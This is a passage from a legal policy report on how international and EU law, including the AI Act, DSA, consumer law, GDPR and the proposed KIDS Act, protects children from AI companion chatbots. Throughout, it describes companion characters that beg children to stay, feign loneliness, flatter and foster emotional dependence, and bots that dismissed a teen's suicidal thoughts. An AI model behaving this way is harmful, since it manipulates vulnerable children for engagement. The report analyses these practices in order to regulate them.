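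The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, would turn some of these concerns into treaty obligations. Article 7 requires each party to have measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy. Article 18 requires it to "take due account of any specific needs and vulnerabilities" in relation to the rights of children and of people with disabilities. Article 15 requires parties to seek to ensure, where appropriate, that people know they are dealing with an AI system. These provisions are very general, so a state could satisfy Article 18 with a detailed law on companion apps or with much less.

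The treaty is also weaker for private companies than for public authorities. Article 3 applies it in full to public bodies and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, including nearly every provider of a companion app, a party must address the risks either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations or by taking "other appropriate measures". According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the EU, a signatory, declared that it would apply the principles and obligations to private actors through its AI Act, while Ukraine, another signatory, opted for other measures. The treaty is therefore unlikely to add much to EU law for providers in the EU. Karine Caunes of CAIDP, an advocacy group, had criticised the drafting committee's text for not fully covering private-sector systems, which she thought had the greatest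 impact.

The treaty had 21 signatories when Albania signed on 15 June 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). At the end of that month, the Dutch Treaty Database listed only one ratification, the EU's, dated 15 May. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the five. The treaty will not take effect until at least three months after the fifth ratification.

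### The EU Charter

Article 24 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives children a right to the protection and care necessary for their well-being. They may express their views freely, and those views must be considered in matters that concern them, according to their age and maturity. The child's best interests must be a primary consideration in all actions relating to children, "whether taken by public authorities or private institutions". This wording is broader than Article 3 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child. But the Charter is addressed to the EU's institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law, so a child could not normally sue a provider under Article 24 alone.

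The Charter matters most as a check on legislation. EU law on chatbots must take children's best interests into account and respect the Charter's rights to privacy, data protection and freedom of expression. The EU's Court of Justice can annul a law that does not. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down a directive that made telecoms companies store data about almost everyone's communications, because the interference with privacy was disproportionate. A law that required chatbot providers to keep or scan every child's conversations could face a similar challenge.

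### Texts that mention chatbots and companions

The clearest UN wording is in the *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and the Rights of the Child* (2025), which the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, issued with the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, UNICEF, UNESCO and several other bodies. Under the statement, AI that mimics human interaction must include "specific in-design safeguards to prevent unhealthy ...". "Unhealthy" implies that some attachment may be harmless, but the statement does not explain how to recognise the harmful kind. It also calls for protection against business models that make money from children's data and attention.

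The 2025 edition of *Guidance on AI and children*, from UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, sets out ten requirements for governments and companies, including safety, privacy and support for children's development, and adds material on AI companions. UNICEF's *Responsible AI for Children and Young People* lists "emotional dependency on companion chatbots" among the novel risks. In June 2026 the agency published a policy brief, *When AI becomes a friend*, which compares the rules in six jurisdictions and calls for regulation that prevents harm instead of reacting to it. UNICEF found that few jurisdictions had adopted measures specific to chatbots. It warns companies not to use its accompanying recommendations for business as a checklist for legal compliance.

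The Council of Europe has no instrument on companion apps. Its *Evaluating the ethical and human rights implications of chatbots* (2026) reports that speakers at a June 2026 session of its biomedicine committee said such apps operate largely outside any dedicated framework and called for an ethical framework for chatbots that young people are likely to use. Its children's rights committee is contributing to a guidance note on social media and mental health, and chatbot companions came up in that discussion as both a source of help and a risk, according to its *Meeting Report* (2026).

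Two other recent texts cover related subjects. A recommendation on online safety, adopted in April 2026, concerns platforms for user-generated content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe’s Committee of Ministers adopted recommendation on online safety* (2026). A private conversation with a chatbot does not clearly fall into that category. Draft guidelines on language models under Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, were due for adoption in November 2026, according to PPC Land's *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (2026). Because they deal with personal data, they are more relevant to what a companion app remembers about its user than to the affection it simulates.

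Neither General Comment 25 nor the joint statement uses the phrase "undue influence", which means influence that weakens a person's free choice by acting on their trust, immaturity or dependence. The comment refers to manipulation and the joint statement to unhealthy attachment. Neither text clearly covers a child who buys something because a trusted companion advised it, if the wording of the advice contains no trick and the child is not emotionally dependent on the companion.

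### How a state's duty becomes a provider's duty

The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child does not bind a company whose companion app begs a 12-year-old not to log off. But Article 4 requires the state to take legislative and other measures to give effect to the child's rights, including protection from exploitation under Article 36. General Comment No. 25 of the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child says that businesses should respect children's rights and that "States parties have the obligation to ensure that businesses meet those responsibilities" (paragraphs 35 to 39).

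The legislature must then turn this into a rule that says whom it binds, for instance that no provider may let a character plead with a minor to stay. It must also name a regulator and set a penalty. The provider has no enforceable duty until then. To comply, it must change the character's instructions, filter the replies or test the product before release. If it doesn't, the regulator can fine it, and the child may have a claim in court. Under paragraph 44, states should provide free, child-friendly complaint procedures and allow collective claims, because few 12-year-olds could bring a case alone.

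A state must protect children within its jurisdiction even when the company is abroad, as when a child in Portugal uses a chatbot run by a company in California. Paragraph 48 also asks states to consider acting on companies' conduct abroad where there is a reasonable link between the state and that conduct.

If the legislature does nothing, the provider has no new duty, and any international pressure falls on the state. The Committee periodically reviews each state's record and publishes criticism. *The impact of General comment No. 25 in the UNCRC review process* (Ringmar Sylwander and Livingstone, 2025) examines how the Committee uses the comment in those reviews. An optional protocol lets children complain to the Committee about their state, but only a minority of countries have ratified it, and the Committee cannot enforce its findings. Scotland made the Convention part of its own law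 in 2024, but that statute binds public authorities, so it would not normally apply to an app company either.

Companies have a responsibility of their own under the UN's 2011 Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, though it is not legally binding. The ITU statement relies on this responsibility when it calls for regular audits and child rights impact assessments, in which a company examines how a product could affect children before and after release. Such checks could uncover problems like those in *The risky new world of tech's friendliest bots*, where Firmino and Vosloo (2025) write that many companion apps lack proper safety guardrails and mention reports of bots that dismissed a teenager's suicidal thoughts. General Comment 25 asks states to require companies to carry out these assessments and publish them. Such a requirement would probably achieve more than another appeal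 to companies.

| Text | Legal force | Who should act on it | Closest provision on chatbots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convention on the Rights of the Child | Binding | States that have ratified it | Protection from exploitation (Article 36) |
| General Comment 25 | Interprets the Convention, not binding | The same states | Manipulation and persuasive design (paragraphs 62 and 110) |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Binding, with a court | Council of Europe members | Private life (Article 8) |
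| 2018 recommendation | Not binding | Council of Europe members | Ban on profiling children |
| 2019 declaration | Not binding | Council of Europe members | Description of unacceptable manipulation |
| Framework Convention on AI | Binding on its parties once in force | States and the EU, if they ratify | Autonomy and children (Articles 7 and 18) |
| EU Charter | Binding | EU institutions, and member states when implementing EU law | Protection and best interests (Article 24) |
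| UN joint statement | Not binding | Governments and companies | Safeguards against unhealthy attachment |
| UNICEF guidance | Not binding | Governments and companies | Material on AI companions |

### Where children's rights conflict

Banning manipulative companions is the simplest way for a government to protect children from them, but a ban restricts the freedom to seek information and express oneself. Paragraph 59 of General Comment 25 allows such restrictions only when they are "lawful, necessary and proportionate". Whether a ban is necessary depends partly on whether a milder rule would work. For example, a rule could forbid companions from pleading with users who say goodbye. The child would still be free to ask and say whatever she likes, and the evidence that such pleas influence users is fairly good. A ban restricts her much more, and the evidence of lasting dependence that would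 justify it is weaker.

However, the Committee accepts precautionary measures, so a government need not wait for conclusive proof. The case for precaution is strongest for very young children. A four-year-old would find it hard to understand that a talking toy does not miss her, and she loses little access to information if shops cannot sell her one.

European human rights officials have mostly argued against broad bans, though with social media in mind. Michael O'Flaherty, the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner, warned that such bans shift responsibility for safety from platforms to children, according to The Sun Daily's *Europe’s rights body warns against sweeping social media bans for children* (2026). At the Council of Europe meeting in June, the media researcher Elisabeth Staksrud said that badly designed restrictions could cut off the children who rely most on digital spaces.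 These arguments apply less strongly to companion apps, which offer no audience, than to social media, where teenagers can reach friends, join campaigns and be heard by strangers. But a ban broad enough to include general chatbots would remove a source of information that many children use for private questions. UNICEF (2026) estimates from data on ten countries that more than 2 million children, or one in ten, turn to AI for advice about their worries.

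Privacy conflicts with protection most sharply in a crisis. To detect that a child is suicidal, a provider must analyse her messages and infer her state of mind, a practice that paragraph 62 raises concerns about. Paragraph 75 allows surveillance only if it respects the child's privacy and is not routine, indiscriminate or conducted without her knowledge. Automatic screening of every message is routine in any ordinary sense. A provider could defend it more easily if it told children about the screening, stored as little as possible and never used the results to sell things or prolong conversations.

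Alerting parents may save the life of a child whose parents had no idea she was in danger, but it may also endanger a child who has just told the chatbot that her father hits her. Paragraph 77 recognises that privacy can be vital where parents are the threat, and paragraph 76 warns that monitoring tools may stop a child from contacting a helpline. A law that requires alerts in every case would be hard to reconcile with these paragraphs, so it would need an exception for danger at home and some other adult or service to contact.

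The UN texts are not fully consistent on parental consent. The joint statement says that AI systems should obtain informed consent from parents or other caregivers before collecting children's personal data, but sets no age at which the child can decide. A chatbot collects data from the first message, so on a literal reading a 16-year-old would need permission to ask about contraception. General Comment 25 is more flexible. Paragraph 71 allows consent from either the child or the parent, depending on the child's age and capacity, and paragraph 78 exempts preventive and counselling services from parental consent. Most companion apps would struggle to claim that exemption, because paragraph 94 says that people with appropriate training should provide online psychological counselling, under regulated oversight.

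Age checks pose a similar conflict, since a provider must collect information about users to know which are children. The joint statement accepts age assurance where it is necessary and proportionate, while the Committee lists mandatory identity verification among the practices that may violate privacy.

Children also have a right to a say in how governments resolve these conflicts. Article 12 of the Convention gives them the right to express their views on matters that affect them, and adults must give those views due weight according to age and maturity. The European Commission consulted 5,000 children while preparing the Digital Fairness Act, according to the Council of Europe report. Two youth ambassadors at the June meeting, from Ireland and Malta, described serious harm from social media but still opposed blanket bans. In UNICEF's *Children’s perspectives on their best interests and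 AI*, children described having to trade privacy for learning, and a Malaysian teenager said ChatGPT can help "but in the long-run they steal our data". UNICEF says companies should design AI so that children do not have to make this trade.

When rights compete, the joint statement tells states to follow due process and determine what is in the child's best interests. This leaves room for judgment, because a child's best interests include her privacy and freedom of expression as well as her safety. The Committee adds that states should be open about the criteria they applied. One government could therefore ban companion apps for younger teenagers while another permits them under strict design rules, and both could comply with the Convention if they had weighed the evidence, listened to children and published their reasons.

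## What does EU law already prohibit?

EU law already prohibits AI systems that manipulate people or exploit a child's immaturity, but only if significant harm has resulted or is reasonably likely. This ban, in Article 5 of the AI Act, has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act also requires providers to tell users they are talking to an AI. EU laws on online platforms, consumer protection and personal data can apply to less harmful conduct, but they predate companion apps' popularity with children, and each leaves out some apps or practices.

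### Two prohibitions in the AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act covers manipulative techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerable people. A practice is prohibited under either provision only if it meets all of that provision's conditions.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | Placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it | The same |
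| Means | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Effect on behaviour | Material distortion, through an appreciably weaker ability to make an informed decision | Material distortion |
| Result | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | The same |

The technique or exploitation must also plausibly cause the change in behaviour, and that change must plausibly cause the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* counts this causal link as a fifth condition and calls the overall threshold high, partly because some elements are very subjective.

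The Act does not define "purposefully manipulative", "exploits" or "significant harm". The main source on their meaning is the European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* (February 2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret Article 5 authoritatively, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025). The Commission wants the prohibitions read narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. It applies them to both general chatbots and companions, and expects their providers to build in safeguards before release.

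Suppose a 13-year-old talks to a companion app every evening. When she writes that she is going to bed, the character begs her to stay, saying it will be lonely without her. She often stays, and after some months she is short of sleep and sees less of her friends. A regulator would have to prove each of the elements above to fine the provider.

### The vulnerability or the technique

The European Commission treats everyone under 18 as a child and notes that immaturity makes children prone to form attachments to AI. One of its examples under Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act is a human-like system that simulates emotional responses to children in a way that fosters unhealthy attachment and manipulates how long they use it. Another is an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture.

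The provider could object that its characters beg everyone to stay, including adults. Under the guidelines, Article 5(1)(a) takes precedence where the exploitation works regardless of a person's particular vulnerability, while Article 5(1)(b) applies where the practice targets a vulnerable group or aims to exploit its weakness. A regulator could answer that exploitation means "objectively making use" of a vulnerability, whatever the company intended. The regulator's case would be stronger if the app had recorded that the user was 13, or if the provider advertised to teenagers.

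Under Article 5(1)(a), the regulator would have to identify a manipulative or deceptive technique, but not prove that anyone intended to manipulate. This helps considerably, because a company's intentions are hard to prove from outside. The European Commission includes systems that learned manipulation from their training data or from human feedback, which also encourages flattery. "Merely incidental" manipulation is exempt if the provider has taken appropriate preventive measures. This exception might protect a provider that tests its characters and filters out pleas but misses an occasional one, though probably not a provider that knows about the pattern and leaves it alone.

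The plea might also be deceptive, because the character's claim to be lonely is false. The provider would reply that the girl knows she is reading fiction, which is a reasonable point about many 13-year-olds. But the prohibition also covers people who notice an attempt to influence them and still cannot resist it.

Loneliness itself does not count as a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, because anyone can experience it, although a regulator can consider it under Article 5(1)(a). *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC and a law clinic at Sciences Po, criticises this omission because companion apps particularly attract lonely people. The omission matters little for a 13-year-old, who qualifies by age, but it leaves a lonely 19-year-old with less protection.

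### The change in behaviour

The influence must be substantial. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a regulator can act against a practice that is capable of distorting behaviour, even if it has not yet done so. Article 5(1)(b) is easier to satisfy here because it does not require the practice to weaken a person's ability to make an informed decision. According to the Commission, this is because a child's ability to make such decisions is already limited.

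The existing experiments would not give the regulator enough evidence. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiment, adults stayed less than half a minute longer after a plea than after a neutral goodbye, which is hardly a substantial change. The provider's own records could be much better evidence. If they showed that young users stayed half an hour longer on nights when the character begged, and that this happened several times a week, the regulator would have a fairly strong case on this element.

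The provider might argue that the plea is only persuasion, which remains lawful. The Commission describes persuasion as open about its aims and says it may appeal to emotion but lets people judge for themselves. The plea does not fit that description well, because the character says it needs the girl when the company's aim is her subscription.

### Significant harm

Significant harm is the hardest element to prove. The European Commission considers how severe the harm is, how it accumulates, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and how long it lasts or whether it can be undone. Harm that would be minor for an adult may be significant for a child.

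Psychological harm counts towards the harm threshold, and the Commission explicitly includes effects on mental health that build up slowly. BEUC's summary suggests that the threshold often excludes psychological harm. BEUC's stronger objection is that the threshold permits manipulation that falls below it.

The Commission gives one example of a companion app that is likely to be illegal and one that is outside the ban. An app is likely to be illegal if its emotional cues make users dependent and encourage addiction-like behaviour, potentially leading to harm such as suicidal behaviour. An app is outside the ban if its human-like design makes people use it more but is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm, unhealthy attachment or dependency. The two apps may have much the same design and differ mainly in their effects on users, which a provider may not know before release.

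The 13-year-old's case falls between the two examples. The regulator could point out that the Commission lists lost sleep, less face-to-face contact and weaker social skills among the harms that addictive services can do to children, and that it recommends precaution where the evidence is uncertain. The provider could reply that experiments have not clearly shown that chatbots cause lasting dependence, and that the girl may have been unhappy already. Under the guidelines, a provider is not responsible for outside causes that it could neither foresee nor control, such as trouble in a user's personal life.

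On these facts the regulator would probably fail, unless it had evidence from many children or internal documents showing that the company foresaw the harm. It would have a much better chance against a chatbot that manipulated a child into hurting herself, because the Commission considers that systems encouraging self-harm meet the threshold.

A practice may fall outside Article 5 of the AI Act even if it closely matches an example in the Commission's guidelines. In February 2025 the Commission listed AI systems for generating child sexual abuse material among its examples of significant harm to children. But in May 2026 it concluded that Article 5's bans on manipulation and exploitation do not cover systems that produce such material, according to its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution of 26 November 2025*. The Commission may have changed its position because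 generating an image does not work by distorting the child's behaviour. The Digital Omnibus, a package that amended the AI Act in 2026, addresses this gap with new prohibitions. These apply from 2 December 2026, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

### Fines and enforcement

A company that breaches Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a companion start-up with a turnover of €20 million could be fined at most €1.4 million.

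National market surveillance authorities, which also check the safety of other products, enforce the ban. They can act on their own initiative, and anyone who believes a company has broken the rules can complain to them, so a parent would not have to go to court. Member states had until 2 August 2025 to choose these authorities, but the European Parliament was still urging them to do so in November 2025.

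### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that users are clearly told, no later than their first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI system. This does not apply where it would be obvious in the circumstances to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

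The European Commission told Parliament in May 2026 that Article 50 would apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus does not seem to have changed that date for chatbots. When the Commission proposed the package, it asked to delay only Article 50's separate duty on providers to mark AI-generated content, and only for systems already on the market. Companion apps should therefore have been subject to the disclosure duty since August 2026.

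This is the easiest rule to enforce, since an inspector only has to open the app and look for the notice. It probably does little against emotional dependence, because a teenager can know that her companion is software and still feel guilty about leaving it. The less intimate chatbot in Kim and colleagues' experiment also said that AI has no feelings, but Article 50 does not require providers to add this. The exception for obvious cases also suits toys poorly, because an adult who reads "AI" on the box knows what is inside but a four-year-old does not. Under the Act's preamble, providers should take such age differences into account.

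Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot does not make manipulation lawful. The European Commission accepts that the chatbot can still distort their behaviour, and Article 5 can apply if the other conditions are met.

The Act also regulates the models that chatbots run on. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include harmful manipulation. This duty may improve a model that many companion apps share, but it does not cover the persona, memory or notifications that an app company adds.

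### Online platforms

The Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates services that carry other people's content. Article 28(1) requires online platforms accessible to minors to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to ensure a high level of privacy, safety and security for minors. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million are exempt as micro or small enterprises. Article 28(2) bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling to users they are reasonably certain are minors.

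The Commission published guidelines on Article 28 in July 2025. It recommends, for instance, that platforms make children's accounts private by default and switch off features that can contribute to excessive use (Galissaire, 2026, *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*). For AI features, the recommended safeguards include warning minors that talking to an AI differs from talking to a person and that its answers may be wrong or misleading. The guidelines are not binding, but a platform that ignores them will need another way to show that it protects children.

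The guidelines could, for example, change how Snapchat presents its chatbot, My AI. BEUC's testers found that Snapchat enables it automatically and pins it to the top of the chat list, as if it were one of the child's friends. A regulator could reasonably question whether this ensures a high level of safety for a 13-year-old.

A standalone chatbot may fall outside Article 28 because the DSA defines an online platform as a service that stores information at a user's request and also disseminates it to the public. In a private conversation, the provider's own software writes the replies, and nobody else sees them. Character.AI is harder to classify because users can publish characters for others to talk to. That public library looks like a platform, but it is less clear whether a child's conversation with one of the characters is part of it.

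According to the European Commission, the DSA could cover a chatbot built into a designated service, meaning a very large platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission has, for example, asked X for information about the risks of its chatbot Grok. Designated services must assess and reduce the risks they pose to minors, and this duty can extend to design. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design, including its push notifications, breached the DSA. The Commission would have no clear basis in the DSA for a similar finding against a standalone companion app that sent the same notifications.

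### Consumer law

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 applies to any business that deals with consumers, whatever its size and whether or not it is a platform. It has no threshold of significant harm, but the authority must show that an unfair practice is likely to make consumers take a "transactional decision" they would not otherwise have taken. Buying a subscription is such a decision, and the Commission's 2021 guidance extends the term to continuing to use a service, for instance by scrolling further through a feed. On that view, continuing a conversation because a chatbot character begged the child to stay could count, even if the child pays nothing.

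Authorities normally judge a practice by its likely effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and observant. Article 5(3) of the Directive replaces this consumer with an average member of an identifiable group if the group is particularly vulnerable because of age, credulity or mental or physical infirmity, and the trader could reasonably foresee the effect on that group. An authority would therefore judge a companion app's begging by its likely effect on an average 13-year-old, even if the same plea would only irritate an adult.

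The Directive also bans aggressive practices, including undue influence. It defines undue influence as exploiting a position of power to apply pressure in a way that significantly limits a consumer's ability to make an informed decision. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that a fictional friend gives the company behind it a position of power. There is a good argument that it does when a child relies on the character for comfort and the company controls what the character says.

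The Directive's blacklist bans some practices in all circumstances, without any proof of their effect. Point 28 forbids traders from directly urging children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it for them. A companion that tells a child to ask her father for the premium version so that they can talk all night would almost certainly break this rule. Point 17 bans false claims that a product can cure illnesses, which would apply to an app that promised to cure a teenager's depression.

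The Directive's blacklist has no entry on simulated distress or on making it hard to end a conversation. The European Parliament's *Protection of minors online* (2025) notes that none of the blacklist's prohibitions refers specifically to digital interfaces, which leaves companies and authorities unsure what is allowed. Enforcement is also mostly national. The Directive is probably still the best existing tool against companion apps that simulate distress to keep users talking, but an authority would have to rely on its general clauses.

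### Children's personal data

Under Article 8 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an online service that relies on a child's consent to process their data needs a parent's permission if the child is under 16. The provider must make reasonable efforts to check that a parent has agreed. Member states can set a lower age, down to 13. The age is 13 in Belgium, 15 in France and 16 in Germany.

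These ages apply under Article 8 only when the provider relies on consent, so they are not minimum ages for using a chatbot. The provider may have another legal basis, such as its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against those of the child. The rules are stricter for sensitive data, including information about health and sexuality, and the provider will usually need explicit consent to process it. Children confide this kind of information to companions, often while talking about something else. BEUC doubts that people in distress, or under constant pressure from manipulative design, can give meaningful consent.

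Providers often do not know that they are dealing with a child. When BEUC's testers gave an age below the minimum, Character.AI and My AI refused to open an account but later accepted the same email address with a higher age, while Replika blocked the address. When the testers hinted that they were younger than they had declared, Replika asked them to confirm that they were over 18, while the other two continued the conversation. Italy's data protection authority had fined Replika's owner €5 million in 2025, partly for inadequate age checks.

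The GDPR also requires companies to process data fairly. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the EU's data protection authorities treat manipulative interfaces as a breach of that principle when they lead people to give up data. A child can also ask a provider to erase what it has stored about her, which gives her some control over a companion's memory. But this does not stop a character from begging her to stay if the plea uses no personal data beyond the conversation.

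### What Parliament asked for

On 26 November 2025 the European Parliament adopted a resolution on protecting minors online by 483 votes to 92, with 86 abstentions. Such resolutions are political requests and do not bind the Commission. Parliament wanted a common age limit of 16 for social media, video-sharing platforms and AI companions that present risks to minors. Younger children would need their parents' permission. Parliament also asked for accurate age checks that protect privacy on these services. It proposed an absolute minimum age of 13 for social media and asked an expert panel to assess the same minimum for AI companions.

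In paragraph 77, its main request on design, Parliament asked the Commission to consider further safeguards for children's chatbots, including "a prohibition of human-like features", and to ensure that children can easily disengage from the chatbots. The extent of the ban is unclear. The paragraph connects human-like features with nudging children to make purchases, so it could mean a ban on using affection to sell things. A literal reading would also forbid a chatbot that plays a historical character in a history lesson.

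Parliament also suggested reviewing the consumer law blacklist in light of practices such as emotional language and the removal of stopping cues. It asked for the DSA's ban on advertising based on profiling minors to cover all digital services. It also asked the Commission to consider making senior managers personally liable for serious and persistent breaches of the DSA's rules on minors.

In its May 2026 reply, the European Commission said it shared Parliament's "sense of urgency". It relied largely on the AI Act and the DSA to address chatbots, and promised to examine addictive design, manipulative interfaces and personalised advertising while preparing the Digital Fairness Act. It left the expert panel to consider whether to restrict children's access. The Commission's lists of the paragraphs it was answering omitted paragraph 28, on the age limit, and paragraph 77, so the most specific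 request about companion design received no direct answer. The Commission proposed the KIDS Act four months later.

### What remained uncovered

The largest gap concerned manipulation and dependence that fell short of significant harm. No rule specifically prohibited a standalone companion app from rewarding daily visits, sending messages as a lonely character or pleading with a child to stay at bedtime. Consumer law might apply, but this would remain uncertain until an authority or court decided a case. The Commission's reply to Parliament described several investigations under the DSA but none under Article 5 of the AI Act.

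The ban on profiling minors for advertisements also has a gap. It covers platforms, so it does not clearly protect a child who confides in a standalone chatbot. In *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age*, Busch, Fletcher and Ledger (2026) recommend extending the ban to all online traders that are reasonably certain a user is a minor. Their think tank, CERRE, received support for the project from companies including Apple, Snapchat and TikTok, some of which already have to follow the ban and would benefit if their competitors did too. The gap still matters, because a companion app collects more information about a child's worries than most platforms do.

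EU law set no minimum age for AI companions, and its toy rules did not close that gap for younger children. Under the AI Act, an AI system in a toy counts as high-risk if it is a safety component, and a toy's conversational software does not fit that description well.

These laws also imposed no specific duty to help a child in a crisis. Article 5 could apply to a chatbot that manipulated a suicidal child into harming herself. But a standalone chatbot that changed the subject when she mentioned suicide, without telling her about a helpline, would probably not have broken any of them.

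## What would the proposed EU KIDS Act require of chatbots?

The EU KIDS Act would require providers of AI companions and general chatbots to protect minors from emotional dependence, whether or not a child has come to serious harm. It would bar chatbots from simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, it would also bar them from using what a minor said in earlier conversations. It sets no minimum age for chatbots. These rules are in Article 14 of the proposal, COM(2026) 681, which the European Commission published on 17 September 2026. Parliament and the Council have yet to approve it.

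"KIDS" stands for "Keeping Internet Digital Spaces", and the proposal is unrelated to the US congressional bill of the same name. Four months before the proposal, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) of the European Parliament's research service noted that the EU had no legal framework specifically for AI companions. The proposed regulation would create one.

The Act's safety duties also apply to social networks, video-sharing platforms, online games and app stores. According to Galissaire, a provider must follow them for every user unless an age check has shown that the user is an adult. An adult who chose not to prove her age would therefore get the version for minors, which on ChatGPT would have no memory between conversations.

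### Which chatbots would it cover?

The proposal defines two categories, "AI companion" and "general conversational chatbot". In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) finds that the definitions can cover both dedicated companions and general-purpose products, but that the boundaries are difficult to predict. Article 14 applies to a product in either category if minors can access it, even if the provider did not intend it for them. In Euronews' *The EU KIDS Act* (2026), the lawyer Peter Caddock warns that the Act as a whole could impose new obligations on companies whose services are not aimed at children.

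A companion app such as Replika is the easiest case to classify. Negreiro and Anaç describe AI companions as chatbots designed for "personalised, emotionally engaging interactions" and name Replika and Character.AI as examples. Their description is not the legal definition, but an app that sells friendship would almost certainly meet any sensible definition. Its provider might argue that its terms of use exclude minors, but this defence would be weak because the duties apply until age assurance has shown that the user is an adult.

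ChatGPT clearly fits the other category. It might also count as a companion, since a user can give it a persona and treat it as a girlfriend. The distinction matters little because the same duties apply to both categories.

A homework tutor is harder to classify. A program that only marks algebra exercises is not a general chatbot in any ordinary sense. But many tutors are general language models instructed to keep to schoolwork, and a child can often get them to talk about other things. If she writes that nobody sat with her at lunch and the tutor discusses it for half an hour, it is doing what a general chatbot does. Its classification could then depend on whether the authority considers what the provider intended or what the product does. The provider could reduce the risk of the tutor being classified as a general chatbot by having it answer briefly and suggest that she talk to someone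 she trusts.

So whether a product counts as a companion or general chatbot at all matters much more than which of the two it is. An AI tutor has no duties under Article 14 unless it falls into one of these categories, in which case it has all of them. These include the limit on memory, which could stop the tutor from recalling that a pupil finds fractions difficult.

### Simulated relationships

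Under Article 14(1)(a), providers would have to avoid design features and system behaviours that simulate interpersonal relationships in ways likely to create emotional dependencies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, described the effect more broadly than the wording does, saying that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Roeingh reads the rule as targeting the design choices that turn companionship into dependency, while leaving companionship itself lawful.

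Roeingh gives the example of a companion app that remembers a child was lonely yesterday, tells her it missed her, promises always to be there and encourages her to come back when she feels misunderstood. Each message would look harmless on its own, but over weeks they may teach the child to take her troubles to the app instead of to people. A rule that checks one reply at a time would miss this pattern, so the Commission has proposed a design rule that covers it.

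The rule would make it easier to act against a companion that begs a 13-year-old not to go to bed. Under Article 5 of the AI Act, the authority must show that the begging materially distorts her behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The KIDS Act would require it to show only that the design simulates a relationship and is likely to make children dependent, whether or not the company intended this.

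It would still need evidence of likely dependence, but the farewell experiments measured extra minutes of conversation. Roeingh considers it a grey area when a chatbot acts upset that a child is leaving, presents itself as irreplaceable, or draws the child away from other people. It is also hard to say where attachment becomes dependence, and the answer may differ between a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old.

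It is also unclear what counts as simulating a relationship. Roeingh points out that consistently empathic, agreeable and human-like replies can feel like a relationship even if the chatbot never calls itself a friend, and ChatGPT often writes in that style. On a strict reading, its provider might have to make it noticeably less warm towards minors. Children would probably lose little, since in Kim and colleagues' experiment the chatbot that said it had no feelings was not rated significantly less helpful.

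Article 9 prohibits designs that are intended or likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use by minors, such as notifications meant to draw them back and penalties for not returning regularly. Galissaire describes the article as applying to social networks and video-sharing platforms. She writes elsewhere that chatbots also face measures against potentially addictive design, but a plain daily reward involves no simulated relationship, so Article 14(1)(a) may not cover it. A notification in which a character complains of being lonely would be much easier to bring under that rule.

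### What a chatbot may remember

Article 14(1)(b) would limit the use of information or analysis derived from a minor's previous interactions. Because it includes analysis, the limit would cover an app's notes and inferences about a child as well as the child's messages. For example, a companion app may infer that a girl is anxious or has few friends without her ever writing so. Recital 32, part of the proposal's explanatory preamble, justifies the limit on the grounds that persistent memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and can reinforce harmful patterns of interaction over time.

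Memory plausibly deepens attachment. Roeingh notes that a companion that recalls yesterday's argument, a favourite song or a recurring fear can seem to know the child. BEUC lists memory among the features that produce persistent, relationship-like engagement, along with emotional mirroring, human-like design and constant availability. The direct evidence is thin. It consists largely of what users write about their companions, and no experiment described so far has compared the same companion with and without memory. The Commission's proposal is therefore a precaution, but compliance is unusually easy to check, because an inspector can tell a chatbot her rabbit's name one day and ask for it the next.

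It can also be dangerous for a chatbot to forget what a child has told it. Suppose a 14-year-old tells a chatbot on Monday night that she does not want to be alive, and on Tuesday asks for help with a goodbye letter to her class because she is changing schools. A chatbot that remembers the first conversation can ask how she is, suggest a helpline and encourage her to talk to an adult, while one that has forgotten it may simply write her a cheerful letter.

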